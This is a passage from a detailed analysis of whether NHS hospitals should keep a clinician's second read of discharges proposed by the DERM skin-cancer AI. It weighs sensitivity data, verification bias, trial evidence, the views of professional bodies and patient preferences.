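The remaining argument is that a check is worth doing only if it changes what happens to patients, which would hold even without a shortage of dermatologists. Second readers rarely find a cancer among the lesions that DERM has cleared. If dermatologists would do more good by spending those hours on other work, the hospital should reassign them. NHS England told NICE that appointments ending in discharge without treatment are "a suboptimal use of highly valuable members of the clinical workforce". The East Anglian clinician gave a similar reason for stopping second reads, saying that dermatologists would have more time for possible cancers.

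Second readers often change outcomes: they overturned 36% of proposed discharges in the evaluation. The argument for discharge without review must therefore be that they seldom improve outcomes. In support of this, the evaluators found only seven cancers among 754 cases that second readers had sent on.

A low yield does not show that the AI is accurate, though, because cancer is rare among referrals. Even if DERM missed half of the cancers in the earlier example, the missed cancers would make up less than 5% of its discharges. A hospital therefore also needs to know the AI's sensitivity before it drops the check.

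Clinicians may find more cancers if they spend the time on face-to-face appointments instead of checking the AI's discharges. At the sensitivity the company reports, the 660 proposed discharges in the example include two cancers. Skin Analytics puts an ordinary teledermatology review at ten minutes and a face-to-face one at 20. At ten minutes each, the 660 second reads would take 110 hours, enough for 330 face-to-face appointments. If more than two of those 330 patients, or about 0.6%, had a cancer, clinicians would find more cancers in the appointments than in the second reads. A second read may well take less than ten minutes. If it took five, more than 1.2% of the patients seen face to face would need to have cancer.

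This calculation treats all the cancers as equally urgent to find, which they may not be. The extra clinic brings diagnosis forward by some weeks or months for patients on the routine list, who already have an appointment coming, while a wrongly discharged patient has none. Edge Health found 24 lesions for which patients came back after a DERM assessment and discharge by a dermatologist, with an average gap of 16 months. Some of those lesions may have become suspicious only after discharge, but a patient who relies on noticing a change could wait much longer than one on the routine list.

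## The case for a clinician checking every discharge

Most people who want a clinician to check every discharge accept the software, but want to keep the check until the evidence is stronger. Some of them work with DERM. Researchers from Unity Insights and the University of Surrey, who interviewed staff at the four NHS sites, told NICE that some clinicians felt strongly that the check kept the pathway safe. These clinicians were nervous about losing it, but did not rule that out for the future.

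The lay members of NICE's committee were more worried and would have preferred a dermatologist to examine suspicious lesions in person. They were particularly concerned about AI working without review, because a missed skin cancer can be fatal.

NHS England argued for autonomous use but told NICE that an "uncontrolled rollout" would not be appropriate. The clinicians it consulted disagreed about DERM and even about teledermatology, but agreed on informed consent, mandatory data collection and human review while hospitals introduce the tool. NHS England proposed keeping the review until the main stakeholders were satisfied that DERM was safe enough to work alone. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much evidence a hospital needs before its clinicians stop checking DERM's discharges.

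### Wrong discharges are silent

A hospital learns that it wrongly discharged a patient only if the patient comes back or another service diagnoses the cancer. The GP might have pressed for a second opinion, but has received the same all-clear as the patient. If the lesion is a melanoma, it may have spread by the time it has changed enough to worry either of them.

When Skin Analytics argued to NICE for shorter waits, it cited a 2007 study that linked delays of two weeks or more in diagnosing melanoma with a 20% reduction in five-year survival. This link does not prove that the delays caused the deaths. But if delay does anything like that much harm, wrong discharges are serious, because they can delay diagnosis for much longer than a waiting list does.

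A second read also helps a hospital learn about the AI's errors. The clinician from East Anglia reported four missed cancers among almost 9,000 cases since October 2021: two squamous cell carcinomas, one basal cell carcinoma and one lentigo maligna, which is a very early melanoma. When the clinician wrote, the trust's dermatologists had only recently stopped reading benign cases. The trust still monitors DERM closely, but without second reads it learns of missed cancers only when they are found in other ways. If its count of missed cancers falls, DERM may have improved, or the cancers may not have been found yet.

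Supporters of autonomous use reply that a dermatologist's wrong discharges also go unnoticed. The clinician at the long-running teledermatology trust told NICE that safety-netting is good practice after any discharge, and that an AI service can standardise the advice patients get. The supporters have a fair point, and unnoticed errors alone do not make DERM more dangerous than a dermatologist. But hospitals can't count on correcting wrong discharges later, so they have to prevent them. They can add a second read or set a more cautious threshold, which produces more false alarms but requires nobody to read the cleared lesions.

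### A reader who makes different mistakes

DERM and clinicians seem to miss partly different cancers, so a clinician who checks DERM's discharges can catch some of the cancers it clears. The academic group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated from Edge Health's data that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, adding a clinician's review could raise this to around 98%.

In the earlier example with 60 cancers, the number of people wrongly discharged would fall from three to about one, because the reader would catch about 60% of the cancers that DERM missed. If the reader also had a sensitivity of 95%, and their mistakes were unrelated to DERM's, they would catch 95% of DERM's misses and the combined sensitivity would be 99.75%. The estimate is lower than that, which suggests that DERM and the reader tend to miss the same cancers.

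Based on the referral figures given earlier, the difference of three percentage points means second readers would stop roughly 900 wrong discharges a year if every hospital in England used DERM and cancer were as common among eligible lesions as among the rest. If DERM's sensitivity is 97%, as in the company's data, and readers catch the same share of its misses, the figure falls to about 500. Hospital dermatologists might still discharge some of those patients at the next step.

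The gain also depends on who does the reading, and NICE specifies only a healthcare professional. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports a study in which an AI model other than DERM did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. An inexperienced reader could still spot a cancer that DERM had cleared, but a hospital should not assume that any available professional would add three points of sensitivity.

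A clinician who checks the photographs may also notice problems that the software cannot detect. For example, a dermatologist would probably recognise an ulcerated lesion, which DERM is not supposed to assess. One clinician, six months into a trial of DERM, warned NICE that the healthcare assistants taking the photographs might not recognise these lesions.

NICE's clinical experts pointed out that DERM can identify only six types of benign lesion and two types of precancer. Someone with a different skin condition might leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis or treatment advice, and then have to wait for a routine appointment. A dermatologist reading the images could often identify the condition straight away, a benefit that would not be included in a count of missed cancers.

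### The same mistake at every site

Dermatologists vary in what they overlook. One might often miss melanomas that are pink instead of brown, but a colleague at the next hospital may be better at spotting them, and a patient who asks for a second opinion gets a fresh judgement. Stanciuc reports that a single algorithm is going into 18 trusts in the South East. If it can't recognise pink melanomas, it will miss them at all 18, and a patient who comes back with an unchanged lesion will probably get the same label again.

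There is no evidence that DERM has this blind spot, but an example shows why one would matter. Suppose 100 patients have pink melanomas and dermatologists recognise half of them. The other 50 go home, and if they all get an independent second opinion, about 25 remain undiagnosed. An algorithm that never recognises pink melanomas sends all 100 home, and would do so again if they returned. It might still match the dermatologists' overall sensitivity by doing better on more common cancers, so a hospital that looked only at the overall figure would not know that one group of patients faced most of the risk.

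One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can fix it everywhere. Skin Analytics periodically releases new versions of DERM, and NHS England told NICE that this makes it possible to compare performance between versions. But a new version can also introduce an error at every site. In either case, somebody has to find out what happened to the patients who were sent home. Second readers could provide part of that information by checking a sample of discharges, so the risk of a shared error does not by itself justify checking all of them. Checking them all would, though, protect the patients outside the sample while the hospitals were still looking for the error.

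### What the professional bodies have said

The British Association of Dermatologists, the professional body for dermatologists in the UK, has been wary of DERM but not of AI in general. Its *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Interventions* (2022) welcomed "appropriately regulated and governed uses of AI interventions". The association then wrote to NHS trust chief executives in December 2022 about using AI on the urgent pathway, and followed this with a clarification.

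Skin Analytics' *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) reproduces the clarification. The association saw "minimal externally validated evidence" that AI was safe outside pilot studies or at scale. It also objected to how the second read worked at the time, arguing that all doctors who diagnose patients on the urgent pathway, including the consultants Skin Analytics employed to review benign results, must belong to the hospital's skin cancer team. The company replied that this rule came from 2006 guidance that experts advising NICE considered outdated, and that its readers were NHS consultant dermatologists.

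In its comments on the 2024 draft guidance, the association told NICE there was little evidence that AI added anything to a well-established teledermatology service. It wanted a comparison of AI, teledermatology and face-to-face care, and said that health professionals provided "the essential human element of care".

The British Association of Dermatologists took a warmer tone in July 2025, when it announced a report on AI in *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025). In the announcement, Rubeta Matin, who chairs the association's AI working party, said that dermatologists were "keen to see if it can safely triage" the many people who do not need to be seen. The announcement calls for clearer regulation, more diverse data and better training, but takes no position on whether every discharge needs a second read.

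The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents doctors who interpret scans or treat cancer, is more restrictive. Its *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but accepts that such systems could play a greater role in time. The statement concerns radiology and oncology, so it does not contradict NICE's decision on DERM.

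The college says regulators should require more evidence when an AI's task is more autonomous or could affect patients more. This general principle applies to skin lesions, and discharge without review is highly autonomous and could greatly affect patients. The college also wants regulators to review significant changes to a model, and it wants a national system through which clinicians can report errors and quickly alert other hospitals. It says this would ease some health professionals' concerns about companies "marking their own homework".

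### What patients want

The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a discrete choice experiment with more than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public across the UK. Participants chose between invented AI tools for detecting skin cancer in primary care. The tools differed in accuracy, cost, where people would use them, whether clinical guidelines recommended them, and the range of skin tones on which developers had tested them. Researchers used the choices to work out how much each feature mattered to participants.

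Every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and GPs cared about this more than patients or the public did. Participants also preferred tools that health professionals use in GP surgeries over tools that patients use alone at home.

This does not establish that patients want a second read in hospital. The features the university lists include neither a second person's check nor the waiting time, the two things a hospital has to trade off. People who care most about missed cancers should want whichever arrangement misses the fewest, and they can't learn which one that is from a survey of preferences.

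The evaluation at four NHS sites is more relevant, because its patients had used a DERM service. According to the evaluators' comments to NICE, 478 people completed a survey and 21 patients gave interviews. Patients were highly satisfied, especially with the speed of the service and the staff, and most were optimistic about AI. But services had generally told them that a dermatologist would also review their images, and for some this was important to their acceptance of AI. Their satisfaction was therefore with DERM plus a dermatologist's review. NICE noted similar views in Edge Health's report, a company report and a study of patients' perspectives by Kawsar and colleagues (2023).

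Polls on other uses of AI suggest support depends on human involvement. In polling for the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported some use of AI in radiology if there was sufficient clinical oversight. Only 41% of people in a YouGov survey would trust a smartphone app that uses AI to spot possible skin cancers, according to the British Association of Dermatologists' *Doctors issue warning about dangerous AI-based diagnostic skin cancer apps* (2022).

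Supporters of autonomous use point to what patients do when a hospital offers it to them. NHS England told NICE that 99.95% of patients at one trust had consented to autonomous assessment, although they could have waited to see a dermatologist. Skin Analytics cited 1,180 survey responses and more than 70,000 responses to consent requests, and said that patients were particularly willing to accept AI if the alternative was to wait weeks for a dermatologist. One person who commented on the draft said they would always choose DERM within a week over a face-to-face appointment in six weeks.

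These figures are good evidence that patients will accept a quick AI result instead of a slow appointment, but weaker evidence that they would give up a second read, which requires no extra visit and need not take weeks. Some patients may also not have understood what they were agreeing to. The clinician six months into a trial of DERM said that many arrived without fully understanding the pathway, despite good leaflets.

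Wanting to see a doctor is also not evidence that seeing one is safer. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred face-to-face assessment because they thought it more comprehensive. A dermatologist can indeed examine the rest of the skin and find lesions that nobody has photographed, but the committee's clinical experts said that services currently lack the capacity for this. For the photographed lesion, NICE found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than a dermatologist who sees the patient. A second read would not provide human contact, because the reader sees only images. The only preference that directly supports the check is therefore that of patients who valued a dermatologist's review of their images.

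The lay members also feared that patients would not trust an all-clear from AI alone and would go back to their GP. The British Association of Dermatologists warned NICE that if people hear about quick AI checks, more of them may see a GP for reassurance, and some of those visits will lead to new referrals. The association asked for research on this. The evaluation at four sites cannot show how often patients return after an unreviewed result, because its discharges had a second read.

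Distrust would have to be widespread to cancel out the time saved. If a fifth of the 660 discharged patients in the earlier example went back to their GP for ten minutes each, the visits would take 22 hours, while ten-minute second reads for all 660 would take 110. The balance would change if GPs referred many of these patients to hospital again. Some of the visits would be useful, because without a second reader, a patient's doubts are one of the few ways a missed cancer can be found. A more reassuring letter would reduce GP visits, but it could delay the return of patients whose cancer was missed.

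## How many cancers the AI would discharge

On the most recent figures, DERM would discharge about two of every 100 skin cancers it assesses if nobody checked its benign labels. The figures come from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 conference poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and four colleagues, all of whom work for Skin Analytics. Between December 2023 and November 2025, DERM assessed 116,419 lesions across 25 hospital services and six in primary care, and the company had a final outcome for 90,236 of them. A lesion counted as a cancer or precancer only if a biopsy confirmed it, but a dermatologist's opinion was enough for it to count as benign.

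The poster gives DERM's sensitivity for each type of cancer, and from this one can work out roughly how many it missed.

| Cancer | Confirmed cases | Sensitivity | Missed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 96.9% | 59 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 114 |
| Total | 9,643 | 97.7% | 217 |

Because the published percentages are rounded, the total could be off by about five either way. Skin Analytics' public summary of the same data, *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, gives matching sensitivities and reports that 1,041 of the melanomas were invasive. DERM missed about 20 of those. The other 39 or so missed melanomas were in situ (still confined to the outer layer of the skin), where delay is less dangerous. More than half of the missed cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. The remaining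 64 or so missed cancers were invasive melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, for which a wrong discharge could do the most harm.

The number labelled benign could be lower than 217. The poster does not state whether a cancer that DERM labelled as a precancer counts as found or missed. If it counts as missed, some of the 217 patients would have stayed on the pathway anyway.

A dermatologist gave every lesion in the analysis a second read, so none of these patients was discharged on DERM's result alone. The data therefore exclude patients whom Chelsea and Westminster has discharged without review since March 2025. The figure of 217 is an estimate of what DERM would have done without the second read.

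### What the earlier studies found

Earlier studies of DERM were smaller, and most found that it missed between 3% and 6% of cancers.

*Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports DERM-003, a trial at four NHS trusts between 2020 and 2022. It tested the DERM software on lesions that dermatologists had seen in person and considered suspicious. Its main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen cancer than to a randomly chosen lesion without that cancer. Guessing would score 50%. The trial aimed to show a score above 90% for both squamous and basal cell carcinoma, but DERM scored between 85% and 90%, depending on the phone used, and missed both targets. The researchers had assumed a true score of 98% because DERM had scored that high on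 stored data, and they conceded that this was perhaps unrealistic for new patients.

In the in-person study that NICE relied on, DERM's sensitivity was slightly higher than the dermatologists'. But the dermatologists' figure counts only the cancers they recorded as cancer. They referred the others for biopsy too, so they would not have sent those patients home. If biopsy referrals count as detection, the dermatologists missed no cancers. The study design made that almost inevitable, because the trial could not count a cancer if the dermatologist neither suspected it nor ordered a biopsy.

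The Chelsea and Westminster trial avoided part of this problem by taking patients before any dermatologist had seen them. Marsden and colleagues reported that the four cancers DERM missed at its live settings were all basal cell carcinomas. With only 67 cancers in the trial, DERM's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%. The calculation excludes seven other cancers (three melanomas and four squamous cell carcinomas) because they had no usable image, lay on a scar or were too large for the lens.

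Both trials ran DERM on images without letting it affect anyone's care. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers its routine use in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. Three of the six authors worked for Skin Analytics, and Thomas sits on its advisory board. The services switched to a newer version of the software in April 2022. The older version labelled 871 of 902 cancers as cancer. The newer one labelled 246 of 248 as cancer and the other two as Bowen's disease. Either label would have kept the patient on the pathway, so the newer version would have discharged no one with a known cancer. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues concluded that hospitals had enough evidence to drop the second read.

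Edge Health's later report for NHS England did find missed melanomas. It covers ten hospital services from April 2022, the month of the upgrade, to January 2024. DERM labelled 40 of 835 melanomas benign in that period. Fifteen of the 40 were invasive, and 23 were in Birmingham, which supplied a third of the lesions. Thomas and colleagues had counted 58 melanomas in Birmingham under the newer version, all of them caught. Either the misses came later, or biopsy results from the first six months were still arriving when the 2023 paper went to press. Edge Health could not explain why Birmingham had so many misses, but suggested that its role as a specialist referral centre might contribute.

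The studies differ in what they count as a catch, so the table is a rough comparison.

| Study | Cancers | Sensitivity | Counted as caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 (Marsden and colleagues) | 259 | About 96% | Any cancer label |
| Chelsea and Westminster trial (Marsden and colleagues) | 67 | 94.0% | Any cancer label |
| Thomas and colleagues, older version | 902 | 96.6% | Any cancer label |
| Thomas and colleagues, newer version | 248 | 99.2% | Any cancer label |
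| Edge Health for NHS England | 835, all melanoma | 95.2% | Any label except benign |
| McLauchlan and colleagues | 9,643 | 97.7% | Not stated |

Skin Analytics or its staff were involved in most of this evidence. Edge Health was independent of the company but analysed data from the company's own services. The study from North West England is an exception. It found four cancers among lesions that DERM had labelled benign over three months at one department.

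### Cancers that neither the AI nor the reader finds

If DERM labels an early melanoma benign and the second reader agrees, the company's data record a benign lesion that DERM classified correctly. The error is therefore counted as a success, and this verification bias slightly raises DERM's measured specificity and negative predictive value.

McLauchlan and colleagues write that every lesion in their analysis had a second read "to avoid verification bias". A second read reduces the bias, because a reader who disagrees with DERM sends the patient on for further assessment and perhaps a biopsy. It can't remove the bias, because the reader can make the same mistake as DERM. The remaining bias depends on the share of DERM's missed cancers that readers find. The next table uses the 217 known misses to calculate the total if readers found 100%, 60% or 30% of DERM's missed cancers. The 60% figure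 is the estimate for second readers given earlier, which came from a different dataset.

| Share of DERM's misses that readers find | All cancers DERM missed | Cancers nobody found | DERM's true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 217 | 0 | 97.7% |
| 60% | 362 | 145 | 96.3% |
| 30% | 723 | 506 | 92.9% |

If readers are as good as assumed in the middle row, the published sensitivity is only slightly too high, but DERM would miss about four cancers in 100 instead of two, a large difference to the patients concerned.

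The bottom row is less likely, but the poster contains a reason not to dismiss it. DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of the lesions that biopsy showed to be benign. Dermatologists had ordered those biopsies because the lesions looked worrying. The lower figure is not a fault in the software, since a harmless lesion can look like a cancer, but it suggests that DERM and dermatologists respond to similar features. If so, they may also mistake the same cancers for benign lesions.

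The second reader may also be less independent than the calculation assumes, because they know DERM has already classified every lesion in the queue as benign and could be less alert as a result. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that clinicians could see DERM's output when they made the final diagnosis. They thought this was unlikely to bias the results, because doctors were generally sceptical of AI and second readers were looking for missed cancers. That is plausible for 2021, when the tool was new to everyone, but may be less so for a reader who has since agreed with several thousand benign labels.

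Patients who come back could reveal some of the hidden cancers. Thomas and colleagues found that no patient the service discharged during the study later returned with cancer in the same lesion. But they counted a returning cancer as a miss only if it appeared within six months, and many of the patients had been discharged more recently than that. In Edge Health's data, patients who returned did so after 16 months on average. Patients who went to another hospital might not appear in the figures.

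Thomas and colleagues defended their method by saying that nearly every study of skin cancer diagnosis has the same weakness, because it would be unethical to biopsy everyone with a harmless-looking mole. They are right, and the bias can also make dermatologists look more accurate than they are and DERM less accurate. These errors partly offset each other in a comparison of DERM's accuracy with a dermatologist's, but not in an estimate of how many people with cancer DERM would send home if no clinician checked its decisions, because a cancer that DERM flagged and a dermatologist dismissed does not reduce the number that DERM missed.

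### The missing patients in the 2023 study

Thomas and colleagues' claim that hospitals could drop the second read drew a critical commentary in the same journal. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), from Cornwall and Sydney, gave it the same title as the original paper, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, and argued that the paper did not support using AI alone. They congratulated Skin Analytics on the device but thought too many patients were missing from the results.

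DERM assessed 10,925 of the 14,500 cases (75.3%). Thomas and colleagues listed possible reasons for leaving out the other 24.7%, such as ulcerated lesions and technical faults, but did not report how many patients each reason applied to. If staff tended to leave out lesions that were hard to judge, DERM's sensitivity would look better than it was.

Thomas and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that about 80% of all patients referred to the two trusts with suspected skin cancer went through these services, so the sample was close to a complete series. This is evidence that the services saw typical patients, but not that DERM assessed a typical selection of their lesions. The two trusts recorded 1,833 skin cancers, while the accuracy figures are based on 1,150. Many of the others were presumably in lesions that DERM is not allowed to assess, and those patients would see a dermatologist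 even under autonomous discharge. The sensitivity could therefore be correct for eligible lesions, provided that staff elsewhere apply the exclusions as carefully.

The commentary's stronger point is about the newer version of DERM, which had a perfect record. Anderson and colleagues calculated how often the services recorded a skin cancer before and after the upgrade.

| Trust | Older version | Newer version |
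|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 1,142 of 7,171 cases (15.9%) | 382 of 4,800 cases (8.0%) |
| West Suffolk | 173 of 1,119 cases (15.5%) | 136 of 1,410 cases (9.6%) |

The recorded cancer rate fell by half in Birmingham and by almost 40% in West Suffolk, although new software should not change how many patients have cancer. A change in local referrals might explain the fall at one trust but is less likely to explain it at both. Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers collected the data. These patients would have appeared not to have cancer in the figures for the whole service and would have been missing from the figures for DERM's accuracy.

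If the cancer rate had stayed the same, the two trusts would have recorded about 980 cases after the upgrade instead of 518, so some 460 would be missing. These would affect DERM's record if it had flagged them less reliably than the others. That is possible because hospitals tend to biopsy the most suspicious lesions first, so the cancers still waiting may have looked less serious to both DERM and the doctors. Suppose DERM had assessed all 460 and labelled 5% of them benign. It would then have discharged 23 of about 708 cancers, instead of none of 248, which is a sensitivity of 96.8%. That is still high, and close to what the other studies found, but a hospital could no longer conclude that the newer version discharges nobody with cancer.

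A backlog may not explain the whole fall in the cancer rate. Referrals for skin lesions surge in summer, and the newer version ran from April to October. If many of the extra patients had harmless moles, the rate would drop at both trusts at the same time. But the older version also ran through most of one summer, so the summer surge could explain only part of the difference.

Anderson and colleagues were less convincing when they called the overall cancer rate of 12.6% suspiciously low. They compared it with rates of around 12% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma alone, cited in a 2004 paper. Excluding basal cell carcinomas, which made up more than half of the cancers in Birmingham and West Suffolk, the rate was 5.7%, close to the national figure of 6.2%. GPs now refer far more people than they did in 2004, so a smaller share of those referred have cancer.

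The commentary also objected that the main specificity figures left out atypical naevi, which can be hard to tell from melanoma. In Birmingham, the newer version of DERM classified 78 of 193 atypical naevi (40.4%) as non-malignant, compared with a specificity of 73.4% for benign lesions. This lower rate affects how much work DERM saves more than how many cancers it misses.

Later data have reduced only some of these concerns. The figures from McLauchlan and colleagues include almost 40 times as many cancers as the newer version's record in 2023, and show that DERM misses some of them. But 26,183 of the lesions that DERM assessed, or 22.5%, still had no final outcome, and the poster does not explain why.

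### Why 99.8% does not beat 98.9%

Edge Health's main result was that DERM had a negative predictive value of 99.8% for melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. This means that about two in 1,000 lesions that DERM did not label as melanoma were melanomas, compared with 11 in 1,000 for dermatologists. Most of this apparent fivefold difference in safety comes from which studies Edge Health compared.

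The NPV rises as a disease gets rarer. Melanomas made up 2.5% of the lesions in DERM's data but an average of 8.1% in the 19 studies of face-to-face diagnosis that Edge Health found. To make the comparison fairer, Edge Health used only the two studies with a similar share of melanomas to DERM's data. Together these had 1,714 lesions, including 47 melanomas, of which the dermatologists missed 13. The benchmark of 98.9% therefore depends on those 13 melanomas, 11 of which came from one American clinic for military veterans.

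That American study included only lesions that someone had decided to remove. Most of DERM's lesions never needed a biopsy, and many must have been obviously harmless. Adding thousands of obviously harmless moles to the American study would have raised a dermatologist's NPV even if the dermatologist found no more melanomas.

Edge Health's own tables include a study that points the other way. At an Italian clinic where 1.6% of lesions were melanomas, dermatologists missed four of 55 and achieved an NPV of 99.9%, slightly better than DERM. The study fell outside the range of prevalence that Edge Health had chosen. Its dermatologists had a sensitivity of 92.7%, and DERM's by the same definition was 92.9%. (This is lower than the 95.2% given above because it counts a melanoma as missed if DERM flagged it as something else.)

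It is better to compare them by calculating each group's NPV at the same prevalence, using the average sensitivity and specificity that Edge Health reports. Sensitivity and specificity average 92.9% and 81.8% for DERM, 86.8% and 82.4% for dermatologists in person, and 92.2% and 87.9% for dermatologists working from images.

| Share of lesions that are melanoma | NPV: DERM | NPV: dermatologists in person | NPV: dermatologists from images |
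|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 8.1% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 19.5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 97.9% |

At DERM's actual prevalence, its advantage over dermatologists who examine patients in person shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2 percentage points, and it has no advantage over dermatologists who read images. Within each column, accuracy stays the same, but the NPV falls by two to three points because the share of melanomas rises. A hospital whose GPs refer only the most worrying moles would therefore get a lower NPV from the same software than one whose GPs refer almost everything.

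These averages are also not a fair comparison, because many of the studies of dermatologists date from the 1990s and several used moles that researchers had picked because they were difficult. Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the mix of patients. The calculation supports Edge Health's cautious conclusion that DERM rules out melanoma at least as well as dermatologists did in published studies, but not the impression that DERM is several times safer. The 99% target for NPV is not demanding, because at a prevalence of 2.5%, software with DERM's specificity could miss a third of all melanomas and still have an NPV of about 99%.

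### One product, one version, one lens

A hospital that uses different equipment can't assume it will get the accuracy reported in these studies. In the DERM-006 trial, described in Skin Analytics' instructions, researchers photographed lesions with the same model of iPhone and two dermoscopic lenses. DERM caught 97.5% of cancers with one lens and 93.4% with the other, at almost the same specificity. Among the 60 cancers in the earlier example, DERM would miss one or two with the first lens and about four with the second.

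DERM's label for a lesion can also depend on the phone used to photograph it. In DERM-003, Marsden and colleagues photographed each lesion with three phones and the same lens. DERM gave the same label to images from the two iPhones 73% of the time, and to images from an iPhone and a Samsung only 60–62% of the time. Its sensitivity for cancer was still about 95% or more on every phone, so most of the disagreements must have been over less serious labels or between one cancer and another. But for lesions close to a threshold, the choice of phone could determine whether the patient is discharged. For this reason, Skin Analytics allows only combinations of phone and lens that it has tested.

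The Birmingham and West Suffolk services used the DL1, the less sensitive lens in DERM-006. When the company pooled three trials that used this lens, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 87.2%, well below the 96.9% in its recent NHS data. The pooled figure probably exaggerates the danger. In DERM-003, a melanoma that DERM labelled as squamous cell carcinoma counted as missed, although the patient would still have seen a dermatologist, and the pooled analysis probably followed the same rule. Some of the lesions also came from patients already booked for a biopsy, whose lesions are harder to assess than those of ordinary referrals.

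Updates to the software can change the results again. The company's 2026 instructions cover version 5, which can use ordinary close-up photographs as well as dermoscopic images. In the company's tests, it caught 98.1% of cancers and 96.9% of melanomas when it chose the most suitable type of image for each lesion. From ordinary photographs alone, it caught about as many cancers but cleared only 51.1% of benign lesions, against 77.5% from dermoscopic images. The instructions cite "data held on file" for these results, so outside researchers can't check how the company chose the lesions or established which were benign.

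Other products need their own evidence. MetaOptima's DermDx caught 296 of 298 cancers (99.3%) in its NHS test, but with numbers this small, chance could explain the difference from DERM's 98.1%. Cancers also made up 29% of the lesions in that test, far more than among ordinary urgent referrals, so the sample was not typical of the patients a hospital would want to discharge. Sensitivity alone cannot show that a tool is useful for discharge, because software that flagged all 1,024 lesions would have caught all 298 cancers.

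Software can also do much worse on new patients than on the images its developers used to test it. *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) tested a tool called DEXI on people at high risk of melanoma. At a threshold that gave 90% sensitivity on DEXI's own test images, sensitivity in the new group appears to have been about 78%. DERM-003 showed a smaller drop of the same kind for DERM.

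The results are weakest for apps that people use on themselves. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis in which 43 smartphone apps detected an average of 28% of melanomas. The apps have since improved, but *From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 comparison of general-purpose AI models for melanoma screening, reports that apps claiming a sensitivity of 95% often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people use them. Developers usually test the software on sharp, well-lit images taken through a medical lens. People at home use different phones in poor light, and may photograph pink or colourless lesions that were rare in its training images.

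The same paper warns of limitations in general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots that can interpret photographs. These models improve quickly, so a newer one may do better than those the paper compared. Results for one kind of system are not evidence about the other, so DERM's record in 90,236 lesions does not show that a chatbot could safely tell someone to ignore a mole.

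## What the second read catches, overturns and costs

Two evaluations counted the cancers found in a second read of DERM's proposed discharges. Second readers found about one cancer per 300 reviews at four NHS sites and one per 78 at Salford. Neither rate is precise, because they are based on seven and four cancers, respectively.

### Four sites, seven cancers

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned the four-site evaluation, which ran from February 2022 to April 2023. NIHR ARC KSS lists 9,649 patients: 4,010 at Chelsea and Westminster, 2,868 at Bristol and Weston, 2,234 at Ashford and St Peter's, and 537 at a community hub in Birmingham.

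According to NICE's committee papers, DERM assessed 4,639 cases and proposed to discharge 45.5% of them, which is about 2,110.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| DERM proposed discharge | About 2,110 |
| Second reader agreed | About 1,360 |
| Second reader overturned the discharge | 754 |
| Hospital dermatologist discharged the patient after an overturn | 307 |
| Patient stayed on the pathway after an overturn | 447 |
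| Cancer found after an overturn | 7 |

Seven cancers in 2,110 reviews is one in 300. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) runs from one in 150 to one in 750. The rate also leaves out any cancer that both DERM and the reader classed as harmless.

### Four cancers at Salford

The Salford study is *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, published in June 2026 by Earnshaw and colleagues, none of whom works for Skin Analytics. It covers the 1,230 lesions that went through DERM in the hospital's first three months of using it, starting in November 2024.

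Salford had a dermatologist remotely review every discharge that DERM proposed. The 711 lesions that DERM flagged were not reviewed remotely, because those patients were going to see a dermatologist in person. The remote reviewers looked at 519 lesions, made up of 311 proposed discharges and 208 lesions whose images DERM had been unable to analyse. They agreed with 231 of the proposed discharges and sent the other 80 to a clinic, where dermatologists biopsied 35 and found four cancers: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma.

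Human review found one extra cancer per 78 reviews, with a confidence interval from about one in 31 to one in 285. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that it may be premature to abolish human review entirely, though they acknowledged that it finds few extra cancers.

DERM also labelled three other cancers, an invasive melanoma and two basal cell carcinomas, as actinic keratosis, a scaly precancerous patch. The label kept these patients on the pathway, so they saw a dermatologist, and the second read played no part in finding their cancers. But in a hospital that gave actinic keratosis a low priority, the patient with melanoma could have waited months. Dropping the second read is therefore riskier in a hospital that also treats DERM's precancer labels as non-urgent.

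The study reported a sensitivity of 95.3%, with all seven of these lesions counted as missed. The published percentages imply about 148 cancers in total. If only the four lesions that DERM would have discharged count as misses, the sensitivity is 97.3%, close to the 97.7% in the company's recent data.

### Why a specificity of 21% says little about triage

Salford's most alarming figure is DERM's specificity of 21%, compared with 61% for dermatologists. At face value, DERM clears only a fifth of harmless lesions and would be almost useless for triage.

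But Earnshaw and colleagues calculated that figure from 353 biopsied lesions. Dermatologists biopsy lesions that look worrying, so the harmless lesions in this group were the ones most likely to be mistaken for harmful ones. Nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that DERM and the reviewer both judged harmless, so the figure doesn't count DERM's decisions to clear them.

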